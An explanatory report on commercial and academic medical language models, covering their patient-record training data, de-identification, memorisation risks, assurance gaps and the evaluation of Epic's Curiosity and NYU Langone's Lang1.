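# Commercial and Academic Medical Language Models: Clinical Data, Deployment and Evidence of Safety

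## The two kinds of model and what it means to assure one

A medical language model is a computer program that uses statistical patterns in a very large body of data to write or analyse medical text, or to predict what will happen to a patient. Like the general models behind chatbots, it works by predicting the next token in a sequence, where a token is usually a word or part of one. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the predictions fit the data better. Hospitals use these models to draft notes, summarise charts, answer clinical questions and estimate risks, such as readmission within 30 days of discharge.

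An industrial medical model is one that a company builds or sells for medical use. An academic medical model comes from a university, a university hospital or a public research body. The usual account, that companies have patients' records while academics have public data and open code, is a reasonable first guess but is wrong often enough to mislead. Explaining where it is wrong requires some vocabulary.

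### Records, training and retrieval

An electronic health record (EHR) is a patient's digital chart. Part of it is structured data, such as billing and diagnosis codes, age, sex, laboratory values and prescriptions. The rest is free text, such as progress notes and radiology reports. After a patient spends a week in hospital with pneumonia, his record will contain a diagnosis code, dated blood results and an antibiotic order, and perhaps a nurse's note that he lives alone and had stopped taking his tablets. The note may be more useful than the codes for predicting whether he will be readmitted, but codes are easier to process.

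Developers have mostly chosen one part or the other. Wornow, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *The shaky foundations of large language models and foundation models*, reviewed 84 medical models published before March 2023 and sorted them into two kinds. Fifty were clinical language models, which take in medical text. The other 34 take in a patient's history as a timeline of events, usually recorded only as codes. Curiosity, a family of models from the US record-software company Epic, is also of the second kind, with tokens that stand for diagnoses, test results, drug orders and stretches of time. It can be called a language model only because it uses the same underlying technology.

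Pretraining is the first and largest round of training. The data need no labels because the model learns to predict the next token, which the text already contains. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set of examples for a particular task, such as several thousand discharge notes, each labelled with whether the patient was readmitted. Pretraining reduces the amount of data that fine-tuning needs. Wornow and colleagues give the example of a model pretrained on Wikipedia and fine-tuned on 100 labelled tweets, which will judge the mood of a tweet better than a model trained only on those tweets. Zero-shot use means using a model on a task without any examples of that task.

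According to *A Survey on Large Language Models from General Purpose to Medical Applications* (2024), most developers of medical models take an open general model and train it further, which needs far less computing power than starting from nothing. The developers of Meditron, an academic model, did this by training Meta's Llama 2 on medical papers and guidelines. Meditron is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it. The team behind Lang1, a model from the New York university hospital NYU Langone, instead pretrained it on a mixture of 80 billion tokens from the hospital's own records and 627 billion from the internet, so about one token in nine was clinical (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, 2025).

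Retrieval-augmented generation does not change the model's parameters. When a user asks a question, software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the model's input. The collection might be medical journals or one patient's chart. A commercial product can therefore process thousands of charts a day without having been trained on any of them. The term "record-trained model" covers only models whose training data include patients' health records. A doctor can compare a retrieval-based answer with the passage it came from, but there is no such passage to check when an answer relies on patterns learned in training.

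### Ranking patients and getting the risk right

Two measures come up whenever a model predicts an outcome. The first, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the outcome above a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

Suppose a model predicts the risk that each of five patients leaving hospital will return within 30 days. It gives risks of 80% and 40% to the two who return, and 60%, 30% and 10% to the three who don't. There are six ways to pair a patient who returned with one who did not, and the model gives the returning patient the higher risk in all but one, the pair with risks of 40% and 60%. Its AUROC is the share of pairs it orders correctly, which is 5/6, or about 0.83. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models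 Improve with Scale*, reported an AUROC of 0.770 for the largest Curiosity model on 30-day readmission, against 0.717 for the best model they trained for that one task, a difference of about five more correctly ordered pairs in every 100.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing all five risks by ten, to 8%, 4%, 6%, 3% and 1%, leaves it at 0.83. The original risks averaged 44%, close to the 40% of patients who returned, but the new ones average 4.4%. A hospital that telephones every patient with a risk above 20% would call four of the five patients using the original risks and none using the new ones.

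The model is poorly calibrated, which means its predicted risks don't match how often the outcome occurs. Five patients are far too few to measure calibration. The normal check is to group patients with similar predictions and count how many have the outcome. Of 100 people with a predicted risk of about 20%, about 20 should return. If only five do, the model overstates their risk fourfold. *Why zero shot clinical predictions are risky*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes how doctors who treat a model's simulated future as a firm prediction may overtreat patients at low risk or miss those at high risk.

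A model can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated within groups of patients. Suppose 20 of those 100 people do return, 16 of them from the 50 oldest and four from the 50 youngest. The true risks are then 32% and 8%, so a prediction of 20% is too low for the older group and too high for the younger one. Waxler and colleagues found good calibration when Curiosity predicted how many visits patients would make in a year, but left calibration within groups of patients to future work.

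Neither measure suits models that answer questions in prose. For these models, developers usually report the percentage of correct answers on a multiple-choice test such as MedQA, which includes questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

### The usual contrast, row by row

A 2025 survey of clinical knowledge in medical language models compares academic and industrial models under eight headings. According to the survey, academics pursue theoretical advances, often using public datasets or limited data from collaborations. They report accuracy and similar scores, publish papers, open their code, and release updates slowly, mostly as new papers. Companies want to solve practical problems and create commercial value, and they have large and varied stores of patient records and images. They consider user feedback and business results as well as accuracy scores, license their technology,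 may keep some of it closed, and update it quickly. Both groups follow privacy rules, though academics perhaps less strictly. The other two headings, training priorities and where the models end up, show the same contrast between theory and practice.

All eight rows are the reviewers' generalisations, many of them qualified with "often" or "relatively". None is based on a count of models, a comparison of release dates or an audit of privacy practices. The row on data has the most support, because the same survey describes more than a dozen commercial products, mostly Chinese, and some of their developers report training on millions of patient records. But the entry for Tencent's model lists medical literature, a database of medical facts and 30 million question-and-answer conversations, but no hospital charts. The survey also covers GatorTron, a model from the University of Florida and the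 chipmaker Nvidia, whose clinical training data was hardly limited in volume. It included more than 8 billion words of de-identified clinical text (text without the details that could reveal who a patient is).

Other rows have equally clear exceptions. Epic's researchers evaluated Curiosity with AUROC, a standard academic score, while Jiang and colleagues at NYU tested Lang1 on length of stay and on whether an insurer would refuse a claim, which are close to business metrics for a hospital. The privacy row is the least credible, because a US university hospital that trains a model on its own patients' charts is subject to HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, just as its software suppliers are.

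Whether a model's parameters are released seems to depend more on its training data than on whether a company or a university built it. Wornow and colleagues found that the developers of almost all the clinical language models had released their parameters. The exceptions included GatorTron and a model from the University of California, San Francisco, which were both trained on private hospital records and were among those that seemed to perform best. Very few teams had released the parameters of timeline models, partly because of patient privacy. These figures are from early 2023, and some models may have been released since, but a university that trains on patient records still faces much the same pressure as a company to keep its model closed.

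### Three questions in place of two camps

It is more informative to ask who built a system, whether its training data included patient records, and who can inspect it. The answers vary independently, as five examples show.

| System | Who built it | Trained on patient records? | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Epic, a vendor of record software | Yes, on coded events | Anyone can read the methods paper; approved researchers at contributing health systems can work with the model |
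| Lang1 | NYU Langone, a university hospital | Yes, with internet text | Anyone can read the methods and results; the hospital holds the records |
| Meditron | An academic group | No, on public medical text | Anyone can download the parameters |
| OpenEvidence | A company | No, it answers from medical literature | Users see the answers and the sources cited |
| ChatGPT for Healthcare | OpenAI, a company | A general model that reads records in use | Customers see the outputs; OpenAI holds the parameters |

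Curiosity is a commercial model, like OpenEvidence, an answer service for clinicians, but it was trained on patient records, as Lang1 was. ChatGPT for Healthcare was not, though it is easy to mistake for a model that was, especially now that it connects to Epic's record software. *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026) reports five health-system leaders' reactions to that connection.

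The first question can have a mixed answer, as with the Curiosity paper, which has authors from Epic, Microsoft Research and Yale. The third question has the most parts, since someone may be able to see a model's parameters, training data or test results without seeing the others. Access to Curiosity is partial. According to Epic's *About Cosmos*, only approved people affiliated with a participating organisation can get direct access to Cosmos, the pool of de-identified records behind the model, and nobody can buy it. In *Comet a new medical intelligence for clinical and operational insights*, Epic offered researchers at those organisations a virtual laboratory for trying out the model from February 2026. This allows real scrutiny by people outside Epic, but they all work for Epic customers.

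### Assurance and the assurance gap

Inspection matters because it can supply assurance, a term from safety engineering for evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Someone other than the developer must be able to examine this evidence, so a developer's test results don't count while they are private. A claim that a model is safe "in healthcare" is too vague to assure.

The evidence needed to assure a model depends on its stated use. A hospital might run a readmission model over last year's discharges, publish an AUROC of 0.77 and use the scores to forecast how many beds it will need. Only the total matters for the forecast, so the hospital needs evidence of calibration, and the AUROC is nearly irrelevant. If a ward manager then starts using the same scores to decide which patients get a home visit from a nurse, a wrong score could deprive a particular patient of a visit, even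 though the model hasn't changed. The hospital would then need to know whether the predicted risks are accurate for older and younger patients separately, what staff do when a score looks odd, and whether patients fare better with the model than without it.

The assurance gap is the difference between the evidence available on a system and the evidence its actual use requires. Nobody can express it as a single number, because how much evidence a use requires depends partly on a judgement about how much harm is tolerable. The gap can widen while the evidence stays the same, as it did on that ward. It can also widen when a developer updates a model, because a test of the old version may not hold for the new one. According to the survey, companies update their models faster, so this is mainly a problem for them.

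Academic models have assurance gaps too, and publishing the code does not remove them. Meditron is among the most open medical models, and it answers 70.2% of MedQA questions correctly. But *Beyond Multiple-Choice Accuracy* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) points to its lower accuracy in identifying a form of lung cancer from radiology text, and to its weaker summaries of radiology and intensive-care reports. Scores on different tasks aren't strictly comparable, because some tasks are harder. Still, a clinic that had only the exam score would not have known how well the model would handle the clinic's reports.

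Exam questions also differ from practice in a more basic way, because they list the possible answers. A correct choice can also rest on bad reasoning. Yang and colleagues cite a test of GPT-4 Vision, an OpenAI model that takes images as well as text, on diagnostic puzzles from a medical journal. The model matched experts on the final answer, but its explanation was flawed in roughly 30% of the cases it got right. Yang and colleagues would still use such exams as a screen, dropping any model that scores under 60% on MedQA. That seems a sensible use, though a much more limited one than a headline score suggests.

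Wornow and colleagues found that nearly all teams developing medical models had shown better predictions than older methods could make, but there was scant evidence for most of the other benefits developers claim, including cheaper deployment. They also judged that the usual tests gave health systems little idea of whether a model would be useful to them. Three years later, *A roadmap for medical large language models* (2026) similarly concluded that performance alone cannot establish whether a model is useful in the clinic.

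Open parameters let an outsider run a missing test, but the test also requires patient records with outcomes attached, which few people outside a hospital can get. Almost all the clinical-text models in the 2023 review used notes from one shared database, MIMIC-III. It holds about two million notes from intensive care at a single Boston hospital, the latest written in 2012.

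## How patient records reach a model

Researchers have relied on MIMIC-III because it is one of the few large sets of hospital notes available to people who don't work for the hospital. Most charts never leave the institution where they were written. Before a developer can train on a chart, someone must establish a legal right to use it. Software then removes details that identify the patient, merges duplicate charts, discards patients with too little data and converts what is left into tokens. Almost every stage can remove information about patients like the one with pneumonia in the previous section, who lives alone and had stopped taking his tablets.

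### The right to use a record

In the United States, HIPAA restricts the use of records that identify a patient. Once a hospital has de-identified a record to HIPAA's standard, those restrictions no longer apply, whoever uses the record, and nobody needs the patient's permission to use it. The hospital can pass the record to a software supplier, and their contract can set the terms for pooling it with other hospitals' records.

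In Europe, the purpose matters more. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of health data except on listed grounds. One of these is scientific research, provided that EU or national law allows it and sets safeguards. Companies can use this ground too, but a university with ethics approval and a public-interest question can meet the conditions much more readily than a company developing a commercial product.

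De-identification also does less to exempt patient records from privacy rules in Europe. Vakili, Henriksson and Dalianis (2024), in *End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models*, explain that "anonymisation" under the GDPR usually means completely and irreversibly removing anything that could help to identify a person. Swapping the names in a doctor's note does not meet that standard, so the note is still personal data and the hospital still needs a legal ground for each use of it.

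### Removing the patient's identity

A program can easily delete a patient's name from the structured part of a chart, where it has a labelled field, but in a note the name could appear anywhere. De-identification software therefore uses its own language model to find names, dates, places and similar details, then deletes them, masks them or replaces them with realistic made-up ones. Vakili and colleagues study replacement, or pseudonymisation, which leaves a note that still reads normally. HIPAA's list of 18 types of identifier to remove does not include a patient's job, though an unusual job and a rare disease together could be enough to identify someone.

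De-identification software sometimes misses a surname, which then stays in the training data. It can also mistake a medical word for a name and put somebody's name where the doctor wrote "fracture", so the note loses the diagnosis. Diseases named after doctors, such as Alzheimer's, are clearly at risk of this error. Developers can make the software flag more possible names, but it will then tend to alter more medical words. In an earlier Swedish study that Vakili and colleagues cite, de-identification affected about 1% of clinical terms.

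Pseudonymising the training text seems to do little harm to a model's performance. Vakili and colleagues fine-tuned 300 models on Swedish hospital text, covering 30 combinations of altered and unaltered data, and tested them on five tasks. Models pretrained and fine-tuned only on pseudonymised text did about as well as the others. The models were small and designed to label text rather than write it, so the result may not hold for a large chatbot.

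Vakili and colleagues also describe an older experiment in which pseudonymisation clearly reduced performance. A program trained to find identifying details was tested on unaltered notes. It scored 0.862 out of 1 after training on original notes and 0.728 after training on pseudonymised ones. This is close to a worst case, because the task depends on exactly the details that pseudonymisation replaces.

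### Merging, filtering and tokens

Much more information is lost when developers select and convert the data. The process is easiest to follow in Cosmos, Epic's pool of de-identified records, because Waxler and colleagues describe how they prepared it for Curiosity. If the pneumonia patient has used two health systems that contribute to Cosmos, software links his charts into one history and removes the duplicates. That history omits care at hospitals outside the pool, so a blank year could mean that he was well or that he was ill and treated elsewhere.

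Partly for that reason, Waxler and colleagues kept only adults with at least two successive face-to-face visits within two years. This and other filters reduced the data from 300 million patients to 118 million. Because patients had to be at least 18 on 1 January 2012, the data include no 20-year-olds treated after 2014, although the records run to April 2025.

The next step converts each history into a sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of 7,105. A diagnosis becomes one to three tokens, depending on how specific the code is. A drug order becomes a code for the drug, without the dose. A blood test becomes two tokens, one for the test and one for the decile of the result. A potassium level slightly above normal and one high enough to stop the heart can therefore get the same tokens. Diagnoses carry a date but no time, so those from the same day go into the sequence in random order. Many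 patients have histories longer than the 8,192 tokens that Curiosity can process at once.

Waxler and colleagues left out notes, images, allergies, vital signs such as temperature, and the record of which drugs staff gave. The pneumonia patient's record still contains his diagnosis code, his approximate blood results and the name of an antibiotic that he may not have received. The nurse's note about his tablets, perhaps the best clue that he would return to hospital, was removed with the other notes. A developer who trains on notes, as NYU Langone did for Lang1, can keep such details but must then deal with the difficulties of de-identifying free text.

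### Five sources of records

Developers get records from five main kinds of source, which differ enormously in size.

| Source | Example | Reported size | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public research set | MIMIC-III, Boston | Under 40,000 patients, about 2 million notes | Independent reviewers |
| University hospital archive | NYU Langone's text for Lang1 | 80 billion tokens | The hospital's researchers |
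| National research data | Foresight, England | 57 million people, over 10 billion events | A public body |
| Vendor pool | Cosmos, mainly US | 310 million patients | The company alone |
| Corporate collection | SenseTime, China | 40 million records | The company alone |

Some dataset sizes can't be compared because their units differ. The 2025 survey of clinical knowledge in medical models gives SenseTime's figure in "records". A record could be a patient, a hospital stay or a single note, so the figure doesn't show whether SenseTime has more data than NYU Langone.

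MIMIC is the smallest source and the easiest to get. Researchers apply for credentials from PhysioNet, the website that distributes it, and sign a data use agreement. Wornow and colleagues point out that the notes stop in 2012, so a model cannot learn from them about diseases or treatments that appeared later, such as Covid-19. Researchers still use the notes. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, a paper from May 2026, describes a prediction model made by adapting OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B to MIMIC-III notes.

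The agreement also affects how researchers work. For *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026), the researchers set their own policy for MIMIC text, running every model on their own server so that no patient's text would leave it. This ruled out commercial models that run only on their owners' computers.

University hospitals avoid the problem of access because they already hold the charts. GatorTron was trained on such an archive at the University of Florida, and Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm supplied about 2.8 billion words for the Swedish models that Vakili and colleagues tested. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the MIMIC-III notes used for one academic model contain 1.38 billion tokens. NYU Langone's hospital text is nearly 60 times as large, though the comparison is approximate because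 models split text into tokens differently. The drawback is that each hospital's archive reflects one institution's patients and habits.

National health systems can give academics records of far more patients, usually with less detail on each. For example, SurvivEHR, an academic model, was trained on 7.6 billion coded events from 23 million patients of British family doctors, according to *SurvivEHR preprint now available* (2025).

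Cosmos, Epic's pool of patient records, is larger still. In August 2025 it held records from 310 health systems in the United States, Canada, Lebanon and Saudi Arabia. Its home page, *Cosmos*, now lists 2,358 hospitals and 52,500 clinics. The number of patients has risen only from 300 million to 310 million since August 2025, perhaps because Epic has few American patients within reach left to add. The number of published studies using the data has grown faster, from 121 to 250.

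Only health systems that contribute their own records can use the data and the tools Epic builds from them. This gives hospitals a reason to join, and each new member makes the pool more attractive to others. A council elected by the members governs the pool.

No outsider can check the count of 310 million, but published studies give some idea of the quality of the records. Waxler and colleagues cite comparisons in which Cosmos matched other national databases fairly well, as well as a study that found fewer lupus cases than expected when it relied on diagnosis codes. A model trained on those codes would presumably reproduce that error.

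### Foresight and the limits of permission

The English model Foresight was trained on records from more patients than any hospital archive holds and had the backing of a public health service, but the project still stalled over permission. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it inside NHS England's secure data environment, a closed computer system for research on patient records. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes de-identified records from November 2018 to December 2023, with more than 40,000 types of event. NHS England reports 10 billion events, while the developers' slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), give about 8 billion. The records lack doctors' notes, blood results and scans, and a member of the project team called the dataset "broad but shallow".

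Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing, but the project's terms did not allow them to see the data, the model or its outputs. In Cosmos, by contrast, the company that supplies the software also trains the model.

Some of the data came from GPs, who had shared them for research on Covid-19. The project's entry in the official register, HDR UK's *CCU078*, describes a model of patients' histories "across the COVID-19 pandemic", and the developers' slides mention the same restriction to Covid-19. But the May 2025 press release was about predicting hospital admissions, heart attacks and new diagnoses in general.

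Weeks later, a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) said that nobody had told it about this use of GP data. NHS England then paused the project, Digital Health reported in *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*. Kamila Hawthorne, the college's chair, said in a statement (RCGP, 2025) that GPs are legally responsible for their patients' data and wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data beyond the agreed scope.

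The dispute is about what counts as Covid research. The researchers could argue that Covid affected almost every part of medicine, so predicting who would fall ill during the pandemic required a model of illness in general. But a model built to predict any next event has uses far beyond Covid, whatever its developers intended. Permission tied to one disease is poorly suited to a general-purpose model, and the same problem is likely to arise wherever patients or doctors agree to a specific study.

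Foresight was still paused in the most recent accounts, which come from medConfidential, a campaign group openly hostile to the project. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* reports that the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner, accepted that Foresight was a Covid project and that NHS England was the body responsible for the data. The regulator's report does not seem to be public, so this claim is hard to check.

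The group also quotes an August 2026 preprint in which the researchers say they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full dataset, and run initial evaluations, but had not asked to export any results before the pause. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) adds that nobody has submitted the project for fresh approval. Outsiders therefore have no checked results to judge Foresight by, more than a year after ministers praised it.

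A change in the rules may not help Foresight. In November 2025 the government planned to open the Covid-era GP data to other research, according to Mediformatica's *joint GP IT committee*, a page of reposted news. medConfidential reports that a formal direction followed in 2026. But the 57 million people in Foresight's data never agreed to take part in studies, and the plan's title, "GP Data for Consented Research", suggests that it covers people who have.

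ZME Science reported that the project excluded people who had declined to share their GP records, but that this opt-out did not cover records of hospital visits or vaccinations. Once the model is trained, nobody can remove an individual patient's record from it.

### Reading a record without training on it

A model can also use a patient's record without any of this preparation. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that hospitals could connect ChatGPT for Healthcare to their Epic systems (*Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT*). The seven launch partners include HCA Healthcare, Boston Children's Hospital and UCSF, a university health system that has also trained its own model.

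A doctor using ChatGPT's connection to Epic might ask what has changed since a patient's last visit. According to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, the doctor signs in with her own Epic account, and the software fetches notes, drugs, diagnoses, visits and test results from the hospital's system. It can retrieve only what the hospital has approved and she already has permission to see. The model then writes a summary with references to the chart. The connection is read-only, so ChatGPT cannot change the record, order a test or send the patient a message.

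ChatGPT could receive much information about the pneumonia patient that Curiosity did not have, including the nurse's note, the exact blood results and his name. These records cannot usefully be de-identified, because the doctor needs to know whose chart it is. Privacy depends instead on access controls and on a contract that HIPAA requires between a hospital and a supplier that handles identifiable records.

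Curiosity's predictions draw on patterns in the histories of more than 100 million people, so it can estimate how often patients with similar codes return to hospital. ChatGPT can read that this man stopped taking his tablets and may identify this as a bad sign based on published research, but the connection does not give it the outcomes of similar patients for comparison. OpenAI states that it does not train its models on content that customers share with ChatGPT for Healthcare.

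OpenAI reports that doctors rated 99.1% of responses safe, based on 4,363 ratings across 27 uses of connected records. The ratings cover how well the model handles a chart it has been given, which is a different skill from forecasting.

### Memorisation and why private models stay private

Unlike text a model only reads in a prompt, training data can be memorised and later reproduced word for word. This is useful when the model accurately recalls a treatment guideline, but dangerous when it reproduces a patient's note.

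Li and colleagues, a Yale-led team, measured memorisation by giving a model the opening of a document from its training data and letting it continue. They counted a document as memorised if the continuation contained at least 30 consecutive tokens identical to the original. Medical models given further pretraining, including Meditron, memorised roughly 10% to 20% of documents in some collections, well above the rates other researchers have reported for general models. Memorisation increased with model size and with the length of the opening.

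The team also fine-tuned models to diagnose disease, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. Diagnosis improved, but the models reproduced 30-token passages from 2% to 30% of the records, depending on the set-up. They also regenerated 3,192 pieces of protected health information, the identifying details that HIPAA covers. One record can contain several of these, so the number of patients exposed may be lower.

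The percentages can also overstate how much private information leaks, because hospital notes are full of standard phrases and a model that repeats a disclaimer reveals nothing about anyone. The test also assumes that an attacker has the opening of the note. A stranger usually would not, though 50 tokens were sometimes enough to prompt a model. Another kind of attack tries only to establish whether a particular record was in the training data. Vakili and colleagues note that this alone could reveal that someone had attended a clinic for a particular health problem.

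De-identifying the Yale notes before training would presumably have prevented many of the 3,192 cases, but not all the harm. In 200 outputs, the researchers found 98 cases of potentially sensitive material outside the standard definition of protected information, such as stigmatising diagnoses and family relationships. Such details make the notes useful, so a developer can't remove them all without losing most of the notes' value for training. Later training doesn't reliably erase memorised details either, since up to 87% of what models had memorised during further pretraining remained after fine-tuning on a new medical task.

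Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. Let D be a set of training records and D′ the same set without one of them. A training method M is differentially private if, for any set of possible results R,

P[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ R] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. If δ is practically zero and ε is 0.1, including one record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%, so the finished model reveals very little about whether that record was there. The usual method adds random noise during training, which tends to make the model worse. The guarantee is also harder to apply to text. A patient may have 50 notes, and protecting each one separately is much weaker than protecting him.

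Developers can also train on synthetic notes written by another model. GatorTronS, part of the GatorTron family, was trained this way, and Vakili and colleagues cite it as evidence that the approach can work well. But the model that writes the synthetic notes may have memorised real ones, and researchers have a poor understanding of how much of that material it passes on.

The remaining option is to keep the model where the data are. NHS England requires the trained Foresight model to stay in the secure environment with the records. HDR UK, the national health-data institute, lists projects on checking whether a model is safe to release from such an environment. medConfidential argues that the model should never leave, and that researchers should test it inside and publish what they learn, such as which patients do better on a particular drug. That would protect patients, but people outside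 the environment would have to trust tests they could not run themselves.

Memorisation helps explain why developers who train on private records so rarely release their models. Under the same constraint, Li and colleagues released their code and the models they had trained on public datasets, but not those trained on Yale's patient records. Other researchers therefore cannot repeat the test that produced the 3,192 leaks, though they can repeat the memorisation tests on exam questions and medical papers.

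## What training on hospital records improves

Developers accept the legal work, data cleaning and risk of leaks because they expect a model trained on records to predict better. Two papers from 2025 test this, one on a commercial model and one on an academic model. Waxler and colleagues describe Curiosity, which Epic trained on coded events from Cosmos, and Jiang and colleagues describe Lang1, which NYU Langone trained partly on its own notes. Both papers report that their model outperformed rival models. Curiosity can make predictions straight after pretraining, but Lang1 did little better than guessing on most tasks until its developers fine-tuned it.

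### How Curiosity learns from a timeline

A patient's timeline begins with tokens for sex, race and age, followed by the patient's visits in chronological order. Each visit starts with a token for its type, then one for the department and perhaps a couple for the patient's complaint. Diagnoses, test results, drug orders and billed procedures come next, and a closing token marks the end of the visit. Thirteen more tokens represent gaps in time, from a few minutes to six months, so a year without contact becomes two six-month tokens. The pneumonia patient's timeline might include this sequence: emergency visit, emergency medicine, cough, pneumonia, white-cell count, top tenth, antibiotic.

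During training, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training algorithm then applies a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If that token was an antibiotic, the penalty would be 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Researchers call the average penalty the loss. The model learns about readmissions because in some timelines a new hospital stay begins soon after a discharge.

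Waxler and colleagues trained three models, with 62 million, 119 million and 1 billion parameters. Their filtered data held 115 billion events from 118 million patients, or 151 billion tokens. They set aside a random tenth of the patients for testing, which left 136 billion tokens for training. They trained the largest model on 1.7 trillion tokens, or about 12 passes through the training data.

Epic shares most of this method with other developers. Curiosity's tokens build on those of ETHOS, an earlier research model. *TWICE* (2026), a paper on simulating intensive-care patients, describes several models of the same type, including one trained on the records of 1.7 million patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. Epic's advantage is having records for about 70 times as many patients.

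### The scaling law for medical events

With a fixed amount of computing, a developer can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. To find the best balance, Waxler and colleagues trained models of ten sizes, from 2 million to 1 billion parameters, at four fixed computing budgets. For each budget they plotted the loss against the size of the model, fitted a curve and took its lowest point. The lowest points followed two power laws:

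N = A × C^0.520

D = B × C^0.512

Here N and D are the best numbers of parameters and training tokens for an amount of computing C, and A and B are constants. With ten times as much computing, the best model is therefore about 3.3 times as large and is trained on about 3.3 times as many tokens. Computing is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so the exponents should add up to about 1, and they add up to 1.03. The exponents for ordinary text are nearly the same, at 0.49 and 0.51.

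The best medical-event models, however, had about 1,000 training tokens for each parameter, far more than text models need. At Curiosity's average of about 1,300 tokens per patient, a hospital group with 1.7 million patients would have about 2.2 billion tokens, which at this ratio is enough for a model of only about 2 million parameters. The group could reuse its data, as Epic did, but would still fall far short of Curiosity.

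Larger models also did better on the clinical tests. The AUROC for 30-day readmission rose from 0.706 to 0.723 to 0.770 across the three sizes. On nearly every task, scores followed an S-shaped curve as the loss fell, and most had not levelled off. This is good evidence that a larger model would score higher on Cosmos records. But more computing can't supply information that the tokens leave out, such as whether a patient lives alone.

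### Predicting by drawing many futures

To estimate a risk, software gives Curiosity a patient's timeline up to the present. The model generates one event after another, drawing each at random from its predicted probabilities, until it has produced one possible future. The software repeats this many times. If a readmission appears in 60 of 100 futures, the estimated risk is 60%. The same futures can also give the risk of a stroke or the likely number of office visits, without training a separate model for each.

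Suppose a patient's true risk of a stroke is 4%, the model has this exactly right, and the software draws 25 futures and estimates the risk as the share of them that contain a stroke. The standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true risk, is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 25), or about 3.9 percentage points, almost as large as the risk itself. There is about a 36% chance (0.96^25) that no future contains a stroke, which gives an estimate of 0%, a 38% chance that exactly one does, which gives the correct 4%, and a 26% chance that two or more do, which gives 8% or higher. Two patients with the same risk could easily get estimates of 0% and 8%.

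Waxler and colleagues varied the number of simulated futures by task. The last two columns show what each number would mean for a patient whose true risk is 4%.

| Futures drawn | Tasks | Standard error | Chance of seeing no event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Contents of one visit; length of stay | 4.4 points | 44% |
| 25 | Number of visits in a year | 3.9 points | 36% |
| 40 | Telling similar diseases apart | 3.1 points | 20% |
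| 60 | First diagnoses; flare-ups of chronic disease | 2.5 points | 9% |
| 80 | Outcomes in diabetes, hypertension and hyperlipidaemia | 2.2 points | 4% |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many futures, and so four times as much computation. In the three groups of tasks where the team varied the number of futures, the gains from adding more tended to shrink above about 64, though results for rare diseases were especially sensitive to the number.

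Drawing more simulated futures reduces only the sampling error. If the model's probability of a stroke is 10% when the true risk is 4%, 10,000 futures will give an estimate very close to 10%. That estimate will look precise but be two and a half times the true risk. Finding such an error requires comparing the predictions with what happened to real patients.

Some futures also stop too soon. In most of the tests Curiosity could generate up to 2,000 tokens, and a very sick patient might use those up well before a two-year deadline. The paper's general formula deals with this as follows:

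risk = futures with the event in time ÷ (futures with the event in time + futures that reach the deadline without it)

Suppose that 6 of 60 futures contain the event, 34 reach the deadline without it and 20 stop early. The formula gives 6/40, or 15%. If the 20 had continued, the answer could have been anything from 10% to 43%. For first diagnoses and flare-ups, the team made up to two more attempts to get unfinished futures to the deadline. For the outcomes in diabetes, hypertension and hyperlipidaemia, they discarded futures that stopped before the deadline, which probably removes a larger share of those in which the patient is sickest.

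### The 78 tasks

Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic unveils AI model for clinical foresight* repeats Epic's summary that Curiosity matched or outperformed most single-task models across 78 evaluations. The paper's results support this, but how often Curiosity wins depends heavily on the model it is compared with. The table below compares the largest Curiosity model with the best alternative in each task, using AUROC where the paper gives it, average error for visit counts and length of stay, and a precision-recall score for the contents of a visit.

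| Group | Tasks | Alternative | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of one visit | 12 | Repeating the patient's past events | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Telling similar diseases apart | 18 | Models trained on a much wider mix of patients | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Type 2 diabetes outcomes | 14 | Models trained for the task | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Hypertension outcomes | 10 | Models trained for the task | 4 | 2 | 4 |
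| Hyperlipidaemia outcomes | 8 | Models trained for the task | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Flare-ups of chronic disease | 5 | Models trained for the task | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| First diagnosis of a disease | 6 | Models trained for the task | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Number of visits in a year | 3 | Models trained for the task | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Length of stay | 1 | Models trained for the task | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 30-day readmission | 1 | Models trained for the task | 1 | 0 | 0 |

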